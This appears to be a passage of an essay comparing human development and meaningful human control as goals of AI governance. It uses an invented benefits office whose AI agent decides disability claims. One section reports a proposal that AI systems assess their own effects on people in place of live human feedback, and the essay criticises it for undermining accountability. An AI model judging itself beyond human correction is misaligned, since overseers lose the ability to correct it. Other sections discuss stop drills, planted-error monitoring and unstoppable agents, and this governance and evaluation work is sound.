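The idea is almost entirely untested. Xie and Cullen present a theory and say researchers still need to study how these capacities develop and interact. The tools for measuring them are unfinished. Nobody yet knows whether such lessons would increase well-being efficacy, or whether people with more of it would catch more of an agent's mistakes. The theory also draws mainly on Western traditions that emphasise individual autonomy, so it may suit other societies less well.

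That limitation leads to a political problem, because whoever writes the curriculum must decide what "ethical clarity" means. One government might teach pupils to question official algorithms, while another might treat trust in them as a sign of moral maturity, and both could claim to be teaching ethical clarity. Teaching pupils to test claims, including the government's, would reduce the danger, but a government that fears criticism is unlikely to teach this well.

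Spreading oversight across society also makes it less clear who is liable. If everyone should be able to spot a harmful system, a company could blame its users for lacking discernment. Xie and Cullen want shared responsibility, but even well-educated users do not meet the tracing condition if no particular user answers for the system.

Xie and Cullen's proposal widens human control rather than replacing it, although they write that their view changes the aim of oversight "from control to cultivation". If cultivation did replace control, an agent that made frequent, instructive mistakes could meet the new aim by teaching the nurse a great deal about prescribing, while patients suffered from the mistakes she missed. Xie and Cullen still describe oversight as the capacity to monitor a system, interpret what it does and intervene. They also consider arrangements that keep a human in the loop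 useful in regulated workplaces, and want organisations to continue complying with the law while investing in people beyond what it requires. They present their proposal as a link between the aims of regulation and the goals of human development.

### Agents and their users' past selves

Michael Schrage, a lecturer at MIT's business school, is more concerned with what happens when an agent does exactly as it is told. In AI research, *alignment* means making an AI system act as people intend. In *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, Schrage (2026) argues that alignment leaves open which of a person's intentions the agent should follow.

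Schrage imagines a chief financial officer who has seventeen recommendations from her agents to deal with after midnight, before a call with investors. She approves nearly all of them. She wanted careful decisions when she set the company's priorities that quarter, but now she is exhausted and wants to empty the queue. An agent that obeys her latest instruction follows that wish over her earlier priorities. Schrage takes this idea of a divided self from the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1978 described self-control as a contest between a person's present and future selves.

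The second part of his argument is that an agent that serves someone's recorded preferences works from what she wanted in the past. If it makes more and more of her decisions on that basis, she has fewer occasions to reconsider what she wants. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy writes in a published summary that an agent aligned with what someone wanted yesterday can "quietly lock" them into being that person. Schrage wants researchers and policymakers to aim instead for the "augmentation of agency", by which he means a greater capacity to revise one's own commitments.

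Schrage proposes two tools. An *agent charter* is a standing set of instructions that a person writes after reflection. A finance chief's charter might tell the agent to flag any supplier contract whose renewal price rises by more than 5 percent. If she later tries to approve one late at night, the agent records the conflict and shows it to her instead of obeying or refusing. With *reflective escrow*, the agent finishes a piece of work but withholds it until the person revises the instructions by changing an assumption, a criterion for success, a constraint or a trade-off. Rewording does not count. He would reserve this tool for consequential conflicts.

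A charter also records past wishes, so it could bind her to them as firmly as any snapshot. Schrage replies that the charter has authority because she wrote it with time to think, far from immediate temptation, and agreed to judge her choices by their results. She may also change her mind, as long as she can see that she is doing so. This is a reasonable answer if reconsidering is easy. Sometimes she knows something at eleven at night that she didn't know when she wrote the rule, such as that the supplier will sell to a competitor by morning. Reflective escrow handles such cases less well, because if her original instructions were right, she has to invent a change to release the work. The rule in his sample charter, that the agent should make it visible when nothing has changed, is better.

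Schrage would also compare what the agent proposed, what the person decided and what happened. Suppose an agent proposes a travel budget of $10 million, the finance chief cuts it to $8 million, and the company spends $10 million anyway. The proposal and the outcome match, so someone who compared only those two would miss her decision and the company's failure to keep to it. But such records need interpretation, because if she defers to the agent 94 percent of the time, that could mean justified trust or inattention.

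He anticipates the objection that people will hate being measured like this, and that constant deliberation could spoil the unselfconscious parts of life. He concedes that most activities don't need this and limits the proposal to strategic decisions, professional judgment and other long-term commitments. He also wants employees to write their own charters. An employer could check only that a charter exists, that the employee agreed to it and that departures from it are visible. Even that may be too much, because an employee whose manager can see every departure has a good reason to write a charter so undemanding that it can't be broken.

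Schrage predicts that over the next decade, people who use agents to avoid deliberation will fall behind those who use them to improve it, even though the first group will report rising satisfaction and productivity. Nobody has tested this, and the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy calls his approach theoretical. He would replace alignment as the main goal but expand human control. The finance chief keeps her thresholds and her power to override the agent, and has to use them more thoughtfully.

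### How helpful AI could deplete agency

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* summarises a broader argument from 2023. It describes agency as people's power to control their future. Drawing on Sen and the philosopher Philip Pettit, it defines this as the ability to choose goals that serve one's well-being, free from domination by others and with the means to achieve them. It argues that people's intentions are not fixed, and that an AI system that helps people get what they want also influences what they want next. Such a system can therefore narrow their lives without deceiving them or seeking power for itself.

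The summary describes a simulation in which human-like agents repeatedly chose among four actions. The value of each action drifted at random, but all four offered the same reward in the long run. A simulated AI system then worked out the best action at each point and raised its value with a force 1/200 of the random drift. Over 10,000 steps, the agents came to choose a single action almost all the time and collected much more reward than without the AI system.

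A domestic example helps to test what this means. A retired man enjoys choir, chess, walking and television equally and gives each a quarter of his evenings. An agent plans his week. After one pleasant evening it begins to suggest television a little more often, and each month he moves 5 percent of the time he still gives to each other activity to television. After *n* months, each of the others has a share of

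0.25 × 0.95^*n*.

After two years, television takes up 78 percent of his evenings and each of his other activities about 7 percent. After five years, each of the others is down to about 1 percent. He accepted every suggestion and could have switched off the agent at any time, so someone who checked only for human control would find little wrong.

Whether he has lost agency depends on Sen's distinction between functionings and capabilities. If he can still sing and the choir would welcome him back, he has changed his habits but kept the option. If he can no longer sing, or the choir has closed because other members' agents kept them at home too, he has lost the option. The simulation mostly shows the first kind of change, because it records what the simulated agents chose. They also never got bored or lonely, as the retired man might after a month of television. The simulation shows that a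 weak but persistent influence can have a large effect, but this does not justify the summary's claim that AI systems are "guaranteed" to reduce agency. *Position* (2024), a later version of the argument, says more cautiously that agency "may need to be" a separate target.

The proposed remedy is to give the loss of options its own penalty. In simplified notation, an AI system would choose the action *a* with the highest value of

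*R*(*a*) − *U* × *L*(*a*),

where *R* is the reward, *L* is the number of worthwhile goals that the action puts out of reach and *U* is the penalty for each. Suppose one plan has a reward of 10 but closes off one goal, while another has a reward of 8 and closes off none. If *U* is 1, the first plan wins by 9 to 8. If *U* is 3, it loses by 7 to 8. The formula leaves the difficult decisions to whoever sets *U* and decides which goals are worthwhile.

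A reader of the summary objected that people value having choices, so an AI system that had learned human values would protect those choices anyway. The reply was that agency needs priority because human values are so flexible, and the retired man's case supports this. By the fifth year he may sincerely prefer television, and an agent that learned his current values would have no reason to mention the choir. But an agent that kept sending him to rehearsals because he once loved them would hold him to his past self, which Schrage warns against. It would be better for the agent to keep the option open than to preserve the old preference, for example by telling him each September that the choir is taking new members.

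*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* argues that people could not reliably assess a superhuman AI system, because it would influence their judgments. The summary therefore recommends the argument's most radical step, which is to remove as much live human feedback as possible from safety evaluations and leave AI systems to assess their own effects on people. This would replace human oversight in order to preserve people's control over their future. It also creates a serious accountability problem, because if the system's concept of agency were mistaken, the people living with the results would have no recognised standing to correct it.

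### Positive alignment

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, would let the people concerned decide much more. The group includes researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare current work on AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, when psychologists learned a lot about mental illness but much less about what makes a life go well. Safety work, which they call negative alignment, is meant to prevent harm, keep AI systems controllable and protect them against misuse. Positive alignment would also have AI systems actively support human and ecological flourishing.

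One reason to make people's growth an aim of AI governance is that an AI system can follow every safety rule and still be bad for its users. Training on people's preferences can reward flattery over truth and quick answers over understanding. Another reason is that developers cannot list every possible harm in advance, especially for agents that act in many different settings. Laukkonen and colleagues hope that an AI system with positive aims would behave better in situations that no rule covers. They acknowledge that harm prevention has clearer criteria for success, and they propose positive alignment as a supplement to such controls.

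Laukkonen and colleagues want researchers to follow people over long periods, because many of the effects that matter develop slowly. Suppose a student uses an AI tutor for an essay. An evaluator who reads the tutor's answers that evening can tell whether they were accurate and polite, but not whether the student will come to write better alone or become unable to start without help. They call the first kind of help a "scaffold" and the second a "crutch", and note that current tests of flourishing mostly consist of single questions and answers. Long studies could track skill, autonomy and resilience as well as mood and loneliness. Because such studies are slow and expensive, they also suggest looking for early signs, such as whether people feel more competent soon after using a system. They argue that a good agent helps someone finish a task while building the skill to do it alone or to supervise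 the agent expertly. Meaningful human control also requires overseers to have this supervisory skill.

An AI system that tries to improve people can easily become paternalistic. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that a user has authorised from goals that someone else defines or enforces. An agent may reasonably question a man's request to open a betting account if he has asked it to help him stop gambling, but the same response is an imposition if the developer has decided that all users should gamble less. The distinction is less clear if he authorised the guidance in January and wants to end it in June, on the evening of a big match. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when an agent may resist such a request. One compromise would be a waiting period that he had chosen himself, after which the agent must comply.

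Consent is also weak if most users accept the settings they are given. Supporters of positive alignment can fairly reply that every product has some default. An agent that keeps people talking for as long as possible also shapes them without their consent. Developers cannot avoid influencing people, but that does not give them the right to decide what counts as a good life.

Philosophers and cultures disagree about what counts as growth. Laukkonen and colleagues contrast Aristotle's life of virtuous activity with Confucian harmony and obligation, and with the Buddhist aim of freedom from craving. If a woman asks an AI assistant whether to take a job abroad while her mother is ill, an assistant that gives most weight to self-direction might encourage her to go, while one that puts family duty first might encourage her to stay. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems to set out such conflicts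 and admit uncertainty, and they want communities to be able to adapt the systems to their own values.

Local choice does not fully solve the problem, because people within a community also disagree. A religious school might set up an assistant that discourages girls from studying engineering, and the school's governors might call that flourishing. Laukkonen and colleagues would favour values that leave room for liberty and disagreement, which would count against the school. They accept that this is a moral choice and that some cultures reject it. Nussbaum makes a similar choice when she sets a threshold of capabilities for every citizen. Both theories limit what a community may do to its members, so neither can be neutral between all views of the good life.

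### Who defines growth, and who is liable

Whoever defines flourishing for a widely used AI system gains influence over millions of people. China's government has taken that power openly, through laws that require generative AI to conform to "core socialist values". Laukkonen and colleagues prefer many separate centres of oversight. They cite a project in which a thousand members of the public drafted principles for one of Anthropic's models. The resulting model was less biased on several measures and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI also surveyed more than a thousand people and changed parts of the document that sets out how its models should behave, but it kept the final decision and rejected some of their proposals because of the risks. The public would have more control if an independent body could overrule the company, or if users could move to another provider without losing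 their records.

Any definition of growth may turn out to be wrong. People can correct the mistake only if they can still change the system, so proposals to make growth the aim of governance also need to preserve human control.

They also need it to establish liability. When an agent breaks into a government website, investigators can usually identify a date, an action and a company. A gradual loss is harder to trace. Suppose that after three years with an AI tutor, a student cannot write a page unaided. The developer made answers easy to get, the school cut its writing classes, and the student chose the quick option most evenings. Laukkonen and colleagues ask who is owed accountability in such cases and what standard should be used to judge success, but they settle neither question.

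They describe two legal models for agents. Under the first, developers or owners are strictly liable for what an agent does, whether or not they were at fault. Under the second, agents have their own legal status and may hold resources to meet their obligations. Strict liability would at least give the student someone to sue, but she would still have to prove that the tutor caused her difficulty. The second model could make matters worse if a company placed the liability with an agent that owned very little. It would be easier to enforce narrower duties, such as offering a mode that gives hints instead of answers, and to hold a named company responsible for breaking them, but these duties would cover only part of what growth means.

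### Control as one part of freedom

Filippo Santoni de Sio helped devise the tracking and tracing conditions, and his later work indicates how much he thinks control can do. In *Human Freedom in the Age of AI* (2024), he identifies three risks. AI gives employers new ways to dominate and exploit workers, may weaken people's capacity to remain in control of their decisions and responsible for them, and may help governments and technology companies steer political debate. Meaningful human control mainly addresses the second risk. The book discusses it in one of its four parts, and the other three cover design, work and democracy.

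A delivery company shows why he needs the others. Its operations manager understands the software that assigns shifts, can stop it at any time and accepts responsibility for its decisions. The company has good control over the software, but the couriers still learn their hours the night before and lose work if they complain. More control for the manager would not help them, but a say in how the software assigns shifts might. In *Book launch*, an interview with Lafuente Alcazar and Dokkum (2024), he recommends participatory design, in which the people affected by a system help to shape it, and presents meaningful human control as a design practice as well as a principle for regulators.

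Santoni de Sio wants designers to promote workers' freedom and democratic participation as well as strengthen human control. His goal overlaps only partly with human development. The three risks are about domination, responsibility and political power, whereas human development also includes people's health and education.

Other proposals keep control at the centre. Liu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, calls human controllability a "prerequisite" for future AI systems and wants countries to adopt meaningful human control as a universal model of governance. Liu also wants people outside the technical elite to take part in governance, which control alone does not ensure. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) gives more weight to people's growth. It proposes AI systems that point out people's possible moral blind spots, and holds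 that control is meaningful only if the people involved also reflect on themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a section headed "Control Is Not the Final Objective", but argues that control remains essential to human agency. As AI agents do more, people would approve fewer individual actions but keep authority over goals, limits and ways to intervene.

The table applies each proposal to the nurse who approves an agent's changes to prescriptions.

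| Proposal | Relation to control | What would probably happen to her approval |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and Cullen | Widens | It stays, and she also learns to question what the clinic asks of the agent |
| Schrage | Widens | It stays for important changes, and the agent shows her when she departs from her own rules |
| *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* | Replaces human oversight | A superhuman AI system would assess its own effects on patients |
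| Laukkonen and colleagues | Adds | It stays, and researchers follow whether patients and staff do better over the years |
| Santoni de Sio | Adds | It stays, and she gains a say in how the clinic uses the agent |
| *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* | Widens | It stays, and the system prompts her to examine her own moral reasoning |
| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | Widens | She may stop approving each change, but people keep authority over the agent's limits |

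Only one proposal in the table replaces human control, and only in part. It takes the assessment of a superhuman AI system away from people because they might misjudge it, but its final goal is still to keep the future under human control rather than to promote human development.

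## One benefits office judged by both goals

Most proposals to make human development a goal of AI governance would also keep human control, so an organisation that adopted one would have to judge its AI systems by both goals. To assess control, it could start with the four engineering properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed. Human development is harder to assess because the Human Development Index is too coarse to show the effect of one AI agent, but two newer methods work on a smaller scale.

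### Auditing a design for what people need

Nussbaum's theory suggests testing whether an AI system pushes anyone below the threshold of a central capability such as bodily health. Ratti and Graves build on her theory but find it unclear where the threshold lies, and their audit concentrates on conversion factors, the personal, social and environmental conditions people must already have to benefit from the system. Auditors identify these conditions and then examine how the system's design deals with them.

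Ratti and Graves use an American case to explain why this matters. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues analysed an algorithm that used patients' spending on health care as a stand-in for their health risks. People who cannot easily see a doctor spend less, so the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. It looked accurate because it predicted spending well, but its designers had in effect assumed that everyone had the same access to care. An agent that decides disability claims could make the same mistake by treating a short medical record as a sign of mild illness.

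The audit has four steps. Developers document how they built the system, and software flags the passages that concern conversion factors or take them for granted. Ethicists or social scientists inside the company study those passages, then meet the developers to improve the design. They might ask why the developers left out scanned paper records. Software reads such records badly, but they may come from poorer districts, and the system would serve residents there less well without them.

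This kind of audit can find a problem before it harms anyone. However, it predicts harm rather than counting actual cases, and it relies on a company to criticise its own product. Ratti and Graves illustrate it with an imaginary scheme that delivers meals to people with diabetes, so they have no results from a real audit.

### Return on Flourishing

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, would measure what happens to people after an organisation introduces an AI system. Their Flourishing Metrics combine surveys with data that organisations already hold, and cover six dimensions:

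- *Physical*: health, safety and access to care.
- *Emotional*: life satisfaction, stress and resilience.
- *Financial*: the ability to meet present needs, withstand shocks and make real economic choices.
- *Relational*: supportive relationships, trust and belonging.
- *Spiritual*: meaning, purpose and hope, whether religious or not.
- *Planetary*: clean air and water, biodiversity and a stable climate.

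If *d*₁ to *d*₆ are the scores on these dimensions, overall flourishing is

*F* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*₆*d*₆,

where the weights *w* add up to 1 and reflect what a society values. When evaluators add up the scores of many people, they can also give more weight to those who are worst off. Return on Flourishing (RoF) divides the change in flourishing by the resources invested, *C*:

RoF = Δ*F* / *C*.

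Suppose a benefits office spends $2 million on an AI agent, and its claimants' average score rises from 0.50 to 0.53. The return is 0.03/2, or 0.015 per million dollars. Clearer letters alone might cost $200,000 and raise the score to 0.51, a return of 0.05 per million dollars. An office that chose by return per dollar would pick the letters, although the agent raises the score three times as much.

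Ruan and colleagues do not want the ratio to settle the matter. They would normally approve an AI system only if it meets five conditions:

- The return is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise.
- No important dimension falls below a floor agreed in advance.
- No group of people suffers an unacceptable loss.
- The result holds up under different weights, measures and time periods.
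- The system does at least as well as feasible alternatives.

Like Nussbaum's threshold, the floor stops a gain in income from making up for a collapse in health or relationships. Ruan and colleagues imagine a company that introduces AI into 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 percent and errors fall by 12 percent, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and a sense of meaning. This might be a success by ordinary business standards, but Ruan and colleagues would have the company redesign the jobs.

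Nobody has yet tested the framework on data. Ruan and colleagues state that they have not calibrated the weights or run a field trial, and that RoF is not ready to serve as an AI system's reward function. Some of the survey questions have long been used in well-being research, but that doesn't show that a combined score could detect the effect of one AI agent.

The framework also measures functionings more than capabilities, so a financial score might be the same for a woman who chose not to claim a benefit and one who could not understand the form.

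### Three ways to run the office

In this invented case, an AI agent decides 10,000 disability claims a month for a benefits office. Every error wrongly denies or ends someone's payments. The office can choose among three designs.

- **Design A.** The agent gets 400 claims wrong. Staff approve every decision and catch 30 percent of the errors.
- **Design B.** The agent also gets 400 claims wrong. Staff study 2,000 cases picked at random, which contain about 80 of the errors, and catch 80 percent of those. Clear explanations let claimants overturn another 150.
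- **Design C.** The agent gets only 100 claims wrong in a normal month, but nobody can stop it. Each month there is a 1 percent chance that it wrongly cuts off all 10,000 claimants.

In designs A and B, a named manager can halt the agent.

| | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors | 400 | 400 | 100, or 10,000 in a disaster |
| Corrected by staff | 120 | 64 | 0 |
| Overturned by claimants | 0 | 150 | 0 |
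| Errors left | 280 | 186 | About 199 on average |

Staff correct fewer errors in design B than in design A. Without the appeals, design B would leave 336 errors and be the worst of the three in a normal month. Its advantage comes from appeals by claimants, who know things about their own lives that are not in the file.

The two sets of staff could be working equally hard. Five minutes on each of 10,000 cases takes about 830 hours, as does 25 minutes on each of 2,000. These speeds are close to real ones at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which pays disability benefits to veterans. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) describes an official in Philadelphia who gave final approval to about 85,300 claims in three years, spending an average of 4.7 minutes on each. Colleagues in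 the same role elsewhere averaged about 21 minutes. Investigators checked 32 of the official's decisions from one six-month period and found at least one error in 27. Some errors were procedural and did not affect payments, but the investigators thought others probably arose because the official had not opened the necessary documents.

The catch rates of 30 and 80 percent are both believable, because real rates vary a lot between tasks. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 percent of the errors researchers had planted. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who reviewed court judgments with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes.

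The example generously assumes that staff never reverse a correct decision. In design A, wrongly reversing one in 80 of the 9,600 correct decisions would cancel out all their useful work. In design B, wrongly reversing one in 30 of the correct decisions they study would do the same.

Design B could also make better use of its staff by sending them the riskiest cases. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated this for the main US food-aid programme. Review guided by risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as review that combined the scores with AI-generated flags for particular discrepancies. The simulation assumed that the flags worked well, which nobody has yet shown. The flags also miss errors that leave no trace in the documents, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. An office that targeted its reviews would still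 need to check some cases at random, because only those show how often the agent is wrong overall.

### How the average hides the disaster

Design C's average comes from

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 99 + 100 = 199.

Design C averages 199 errors a month, which is clearly better than design A and almost as good as design B. In 99 months out of 100 it makes 100 errors, but in the other month everybody loses their payments. The chance of at least one such month is about 11 percent over a year and 45 percent over five years.

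The ranking also depends heavily on the 1 percent monthly risk of a disaster. If the risk were below about 0.87 percent, design C would have the lowest average of the three. The office could hardly establish from experience that the risk was that low. Even at 1 percent, it would probably get through five years without a disaster. It would need almost 29 years without one to be 95 percent confident that the risk was below 0.87 percent.

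Ten thousand refusals at once are also worse than the same number spread over many years. Relatives, charities and landlords can often help one person through a bad month, but they can't help a whole city's claimants at once. An appeals service that overturned 150 decisions a month, as in design B, would need more than five years to correct everyone's payments.

A trial of the kind that Ruan and colleagues propose would probably miss the danger in design C. A twelve-month pilot has an 89 percent chance of passing without a disaster. In that case, evaluators would see about 1,200 errors, compared with 2,232 for design B and 3,360 for design A, and no group would have fallen below any floor. They would reject design C only if they also counted harms that had not happened yet. An inspector checking for human control could find the defect on the first day by asking someone to stop the agent.

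Adding a stop button to design C would not undo a sudden cut-off, so the office would also need a hard limit on the agent, such as a maximum of 20 terminated payments a day without a manager's consent. A stricter option is to let software approve claims but never refuse them. The VA does this with some benefits for the families of dead veterans, as the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) explains. The software passes any claim it cannot grant to a member of staff. It can still pay the wrong person or amount, but it can't refuse a whole city's claims.

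### The verdicts under each goal

The four questions used to compare earlier cases give different results for the three designs.

| Question | Goal | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it secure? | Control | A veto over every decision, which staff seldom use well | Close study of a fifth of the cases, and the power to halt the agent | No power to intervene |
| | Development | An income for most claimants, with little help after a mistake | An income, and a real chance to correct a mistake | An income for nearly everyone until a disaster |
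| For whom? | Control | Staff and their manager | Staff, their manager and, in part, claimants | Nobody |
| | Development | Claimants whose problems staff notice | Claimants, especially those able to appeal | Claimants in normal months |
| What does an evaluator inspect? | Control | Errors that staff miss, time per case | Results of the random checks, stop drills | Whether anything can halt the agent |
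| | Development | What refused claimants can do next | Who appeals, who wins and how long it takes | How claimants would live if payments stopped |
| What counts as failure? | Control | Errors that staff formally approved | Harmful decisions that nobody saw in time | A mass cut-off that nobody could stop |
| | Development | 280 people without an income they are due | 186 such people, perhaps the least able to appeal | 100 such people, or 10,000 |

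Design C does not give people meaningful control, however well it does on average. People who put control first would reject it for that reason alone. Supporters of human development can also reject it, but they first have to estimate the risk of a month without payments, which could push thousands of people below any reasonable threshold.

Supporters of human control will disagree about designs A and B. Someone who believes that nobody should lose an income without a human decision will prefer design A, since in design B 8,000 of the decisions take effect without anyone at the office reading them first. Those who want control to be more than a formality will probably prefer design B, because its staff have time to understand the cases they see and would soon find a general fault through their random sample. Staff can also use the sample to estimate the agent's error rate. If they find 64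 errors in 2,000 cases and tests show that they catch 80 percent of errors, the true rate is about 4 percent.

Design B is the best of the three for human development, provided that the right to appeal is a real opportunity. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes Marie Noon, a Michigan woman who qualified for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state refused her in 2025 because of an error in its benefits system, and she had to push back for months before it reversed the decision. Many claimants would find this much harder than Noon, a former bank manager who is comfortable with technology.

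This affects who bears the remaining errors. Of the 336 claimants whose cases staff did not correct in design B, suppose that half deal easily with official letters and half do not. If 130 of the first group win their appeals and only 20 of the second do, 148 of the remaining 186 errors fall on people who struggle with letters. Appeals have then reduced the total but concentrated the harm on those with the fewest other options. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) discusses a similar hypothetical system and holds that applicants must be able to understand an adverse decision and correct it without bearing too much of the burden. The office could meet that standard by telephoning refused claimants and continuing their payments during an appeal.

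An office could combine the designs by taking the more accurate agent from design C, limiting what it may do, and adding the staff and letters from design B. If staff and claimants corrected the same shares of errors as before, only about 46 of the 100 would remain. But they might correct a smaller share, because the mistakes that a more accurate system still makes can be harder to spot. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that stricter face recognition settings reduced the number of false matches, but at the strictest setting the share that reviewers caught dropped by more than half.

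### Evidence of control

The office would need to test whether somebody can stop the agent in time. In an unannounced drill, an engineer could make a test copy of the agent refuse every claim. Evaluators would record how long it took for an alarm to sound, for someone to review it and for that person to fix the problem. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes these three intervals as a measure of oversight at AI companies.

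The drill should continue after the agent stops. At 21 minutes a case, staff would need 3,500 hours to decide a month's claims by hand, more than four times the 830 hours they spend on review. A manager who knows that claims will pile up may hesitate to halt the agent, even if the stop button works.

Evaluators could measure error detection by planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues also suggest, and removing them before any letters go out. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* recommends reporting the share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers, and cites the use of samples with undisclosed results in laboratory testing. The score should count corrected decisions, because reviewers can notice an error without acting on it. The experts in *EduPanel* changed only 21 percent of their own ratings when the AI system's rating was a planted error, and 17 percent when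 it was correct.

As with the hiring program, counting overrides is a poor substitute for checking whether they were justified. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) found that staff overrode the warnings and calculations of the VA's claims software about 50,800 times in six months. The investigators judged the decisions sound for three types of override. For the other two, 37 percent of about 26,600 overrides were unwarranted or lacked a valid justification. The VA was not reviewing overrides regularly.

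To judge whether someone is responsible for an automated system, evaluators should look beyond the name on a chart and trace a few real warnings to see who received them, whether that person could order a change, and what happened. In April 2020, an analyst reported that the VA's automated decisions on death benefits failed to list all the evidence. Staff closed the report that month, but the VA Office of Inspector General found the same defect in decisions from 2023 and 2024. Evaluators should also check what the public's representatives know. A 2022 law required the VA to explain to Congress how it would avoid fully automated decisions, but the VA's plan did not disclose that software was already granting some death benefits with no human involvement.

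### Evidence of human development

Payment records can show who receives a benefit, but not what refused claimants are able to do. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (2025), which simulates policies on homelessness, represents a person's capabilities as the set of actions possible for them. Evaluators could adapt this idea for interviews, asking a sample of refused claimants whether they could understand the letter, obtain a doctor's report, reach an adviser and appeal before the rent was due. Each "no" would identify an obstacle that the office might remove.

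Interviewers would have to ask claimants directly about practical constraints. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how well AI systems get from formal rights to people's actual circumstances, starts from the observation that people often leave these out. A claimant may write "I did not attend the assessment" without mentioning that the only bus left before her carer arrived.

Evaluators also need to know how many claimants appeal, how many succeed, how long they wait and who never appeals. They should read the office's letters too, since an agent can pay people correctly and explain its decisions badly. The VA Office of Inspector General reviewed about 8,100 automated decisions. It estimated that at least 2 percent led to improper payments, but nearly all of the decisions or letters had some legal or procedural deficiency. At least 7,000 omitted findings in the claimant's favour. These claimants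 had won, so few had an immediate reason to object, but such findings normally bind officials who later decide the same claim.

Staff skill is evidence for both goals. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, explain why a good agent makes that skill hard to preserve. The better an automated checker works, the less an organisation gains from its employees' skill while the checker is running, so the less it will spend on keeping them in practice. In their numerical illustration, an organisation with a weaker checker detects 86.8 percent of errors while the checker is running and 75.0 percent when it first fails. With a better checker, the figures are 99.3 percent and 21.5 percent.

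These figures come from a model, not a workplace, but they give the office a good reason to test its staff every year without the agent and to start retraining early. Suppose new training takes four months to have an effect and staff lose a tenth of their remaining skill each month. By the time the training helps, three months of losses have reduced their skill to 0.9³, or about 73 percent, of its starting level. To stay at or above the minimum the office requires, staff would have to start with about 1.37 times that minimum.

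Gan and Gan also distinguish between ensuring a minimum level of detection and minimising expected cost. In their model, an organisation with the best checker would have to spend about 15 percent more to detect at least half of the errors whenever the checker failed. An office that only minimised average costs would not spend the extra money, for much the same reason that design C looks attractive on average.

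### Finding out what the agent caused

Claimants may be better off a year after the agent is introduced because rents have fallen or a new advice centre has opened. Ruan and colleagues want to know what would have happened otherwise, but their formula for RoF only subtracts the score in one period from the score in the next. If the score rises from 0.50 to 0.53 in districts with the agent and from 0.50 to 0.52 in similar districts without it, the agent has probably added about 0.01, rather than the 0.03 the formula would give. Introducing the agent in some districts a year before others would make this comparison possible.

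An evaluator also needs to know how well people did the job before. The American Legion Department of California reports that VA staff made at least one error in about 34 percent of cases in which the VA proposed or completed a cut in disability benefits. That figure includes incomplete notices as well as wrong decisions, so an agent with a 4 percent error rate might seem better by comparison than it is. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, Hogan (2026) reports VA employees' complaints that an automated tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. These complaints are a good reason to investigate, though new rules or a surge in claims could also cause errors to rise during a period of automation.

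Attribution is difficult for control as well. Software that selects the evidence and an official who trusts it may both contribute to a wrong decision. According to The War Horse, VA software helps staff with claims under more than 170 diagnostic codes, and an official stresses that it does not make the final decision. But a 2023 inspector general's report found that it missed relevant information, which led to inaccurate decisions. If staff catch a smaller share of errors over time, they may have become less careful, or the remaining errors may have become harder to see. Evaluators can separate these explanations by planting errors of equal difficulty each year.

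### Slow effects and lowered expectations

Some harm would appear only after several years. Claimants who have heard that the agent rejects everyone with back pain may stop applying, and the error rate would improve without their claims. Ruan and colleagues similarly warn that a person's loneliness score can stay the same while she spends less time with others and has fewer people to call when she is ill. The office could detect such harm only by following the same people for years and including eligible people who never applied.

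Measures of control can also miss problems that take years to appear. A stop drill in the agent's first year involves staff who used to decide claims by hand, but five years later their successors may never have done so. Nuclear regulators deal with this by requiring regular practice. Gan and Gan note that a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to stay active. A benefits office could set a similar minimum for claims decided without the agent.

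Satisfaction surveys would miss harm to people who, as Sen warned, have adjusted their hopes to their circumstances. A man whom the office has refused three times may say he is satisfied with a fourth refusal because it came within a day.

Reviewers can lower their expectations in the same way. Staff in design A might sincerely report that they are in control, because they can refuse any decision and have forgotten what reading a whole file was like. Testing them with planted errors would show how well their confidence matches their performance.

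### When a measure becomes a target

When managers reward people for meeting a numerical target, the number tends to improve more than the work does. The fast official in Philadelphia contributed more than 35 percent of the regional office's target for completed claims in each of the three years, and that target was part of the director's performance standards. The official also met the quality standard, but inspectors normally looked at only three cases a month, less than 1 percent of the official's work. On paper, therefore, an experienced person had approved every claim and passed every check.

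Targets for outcomes can do even more damage. US states audit a random sample of food-aid cases each month, much as the staff do in design B. Under a 2025 law, states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. Chohlas-Wood notes that some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme altogether to avoid paying. Either step could save a state money while families lost their food aid. The sample also covers only households that receive benefits, so the error rate would not include eligible families the state wrongly turned away.

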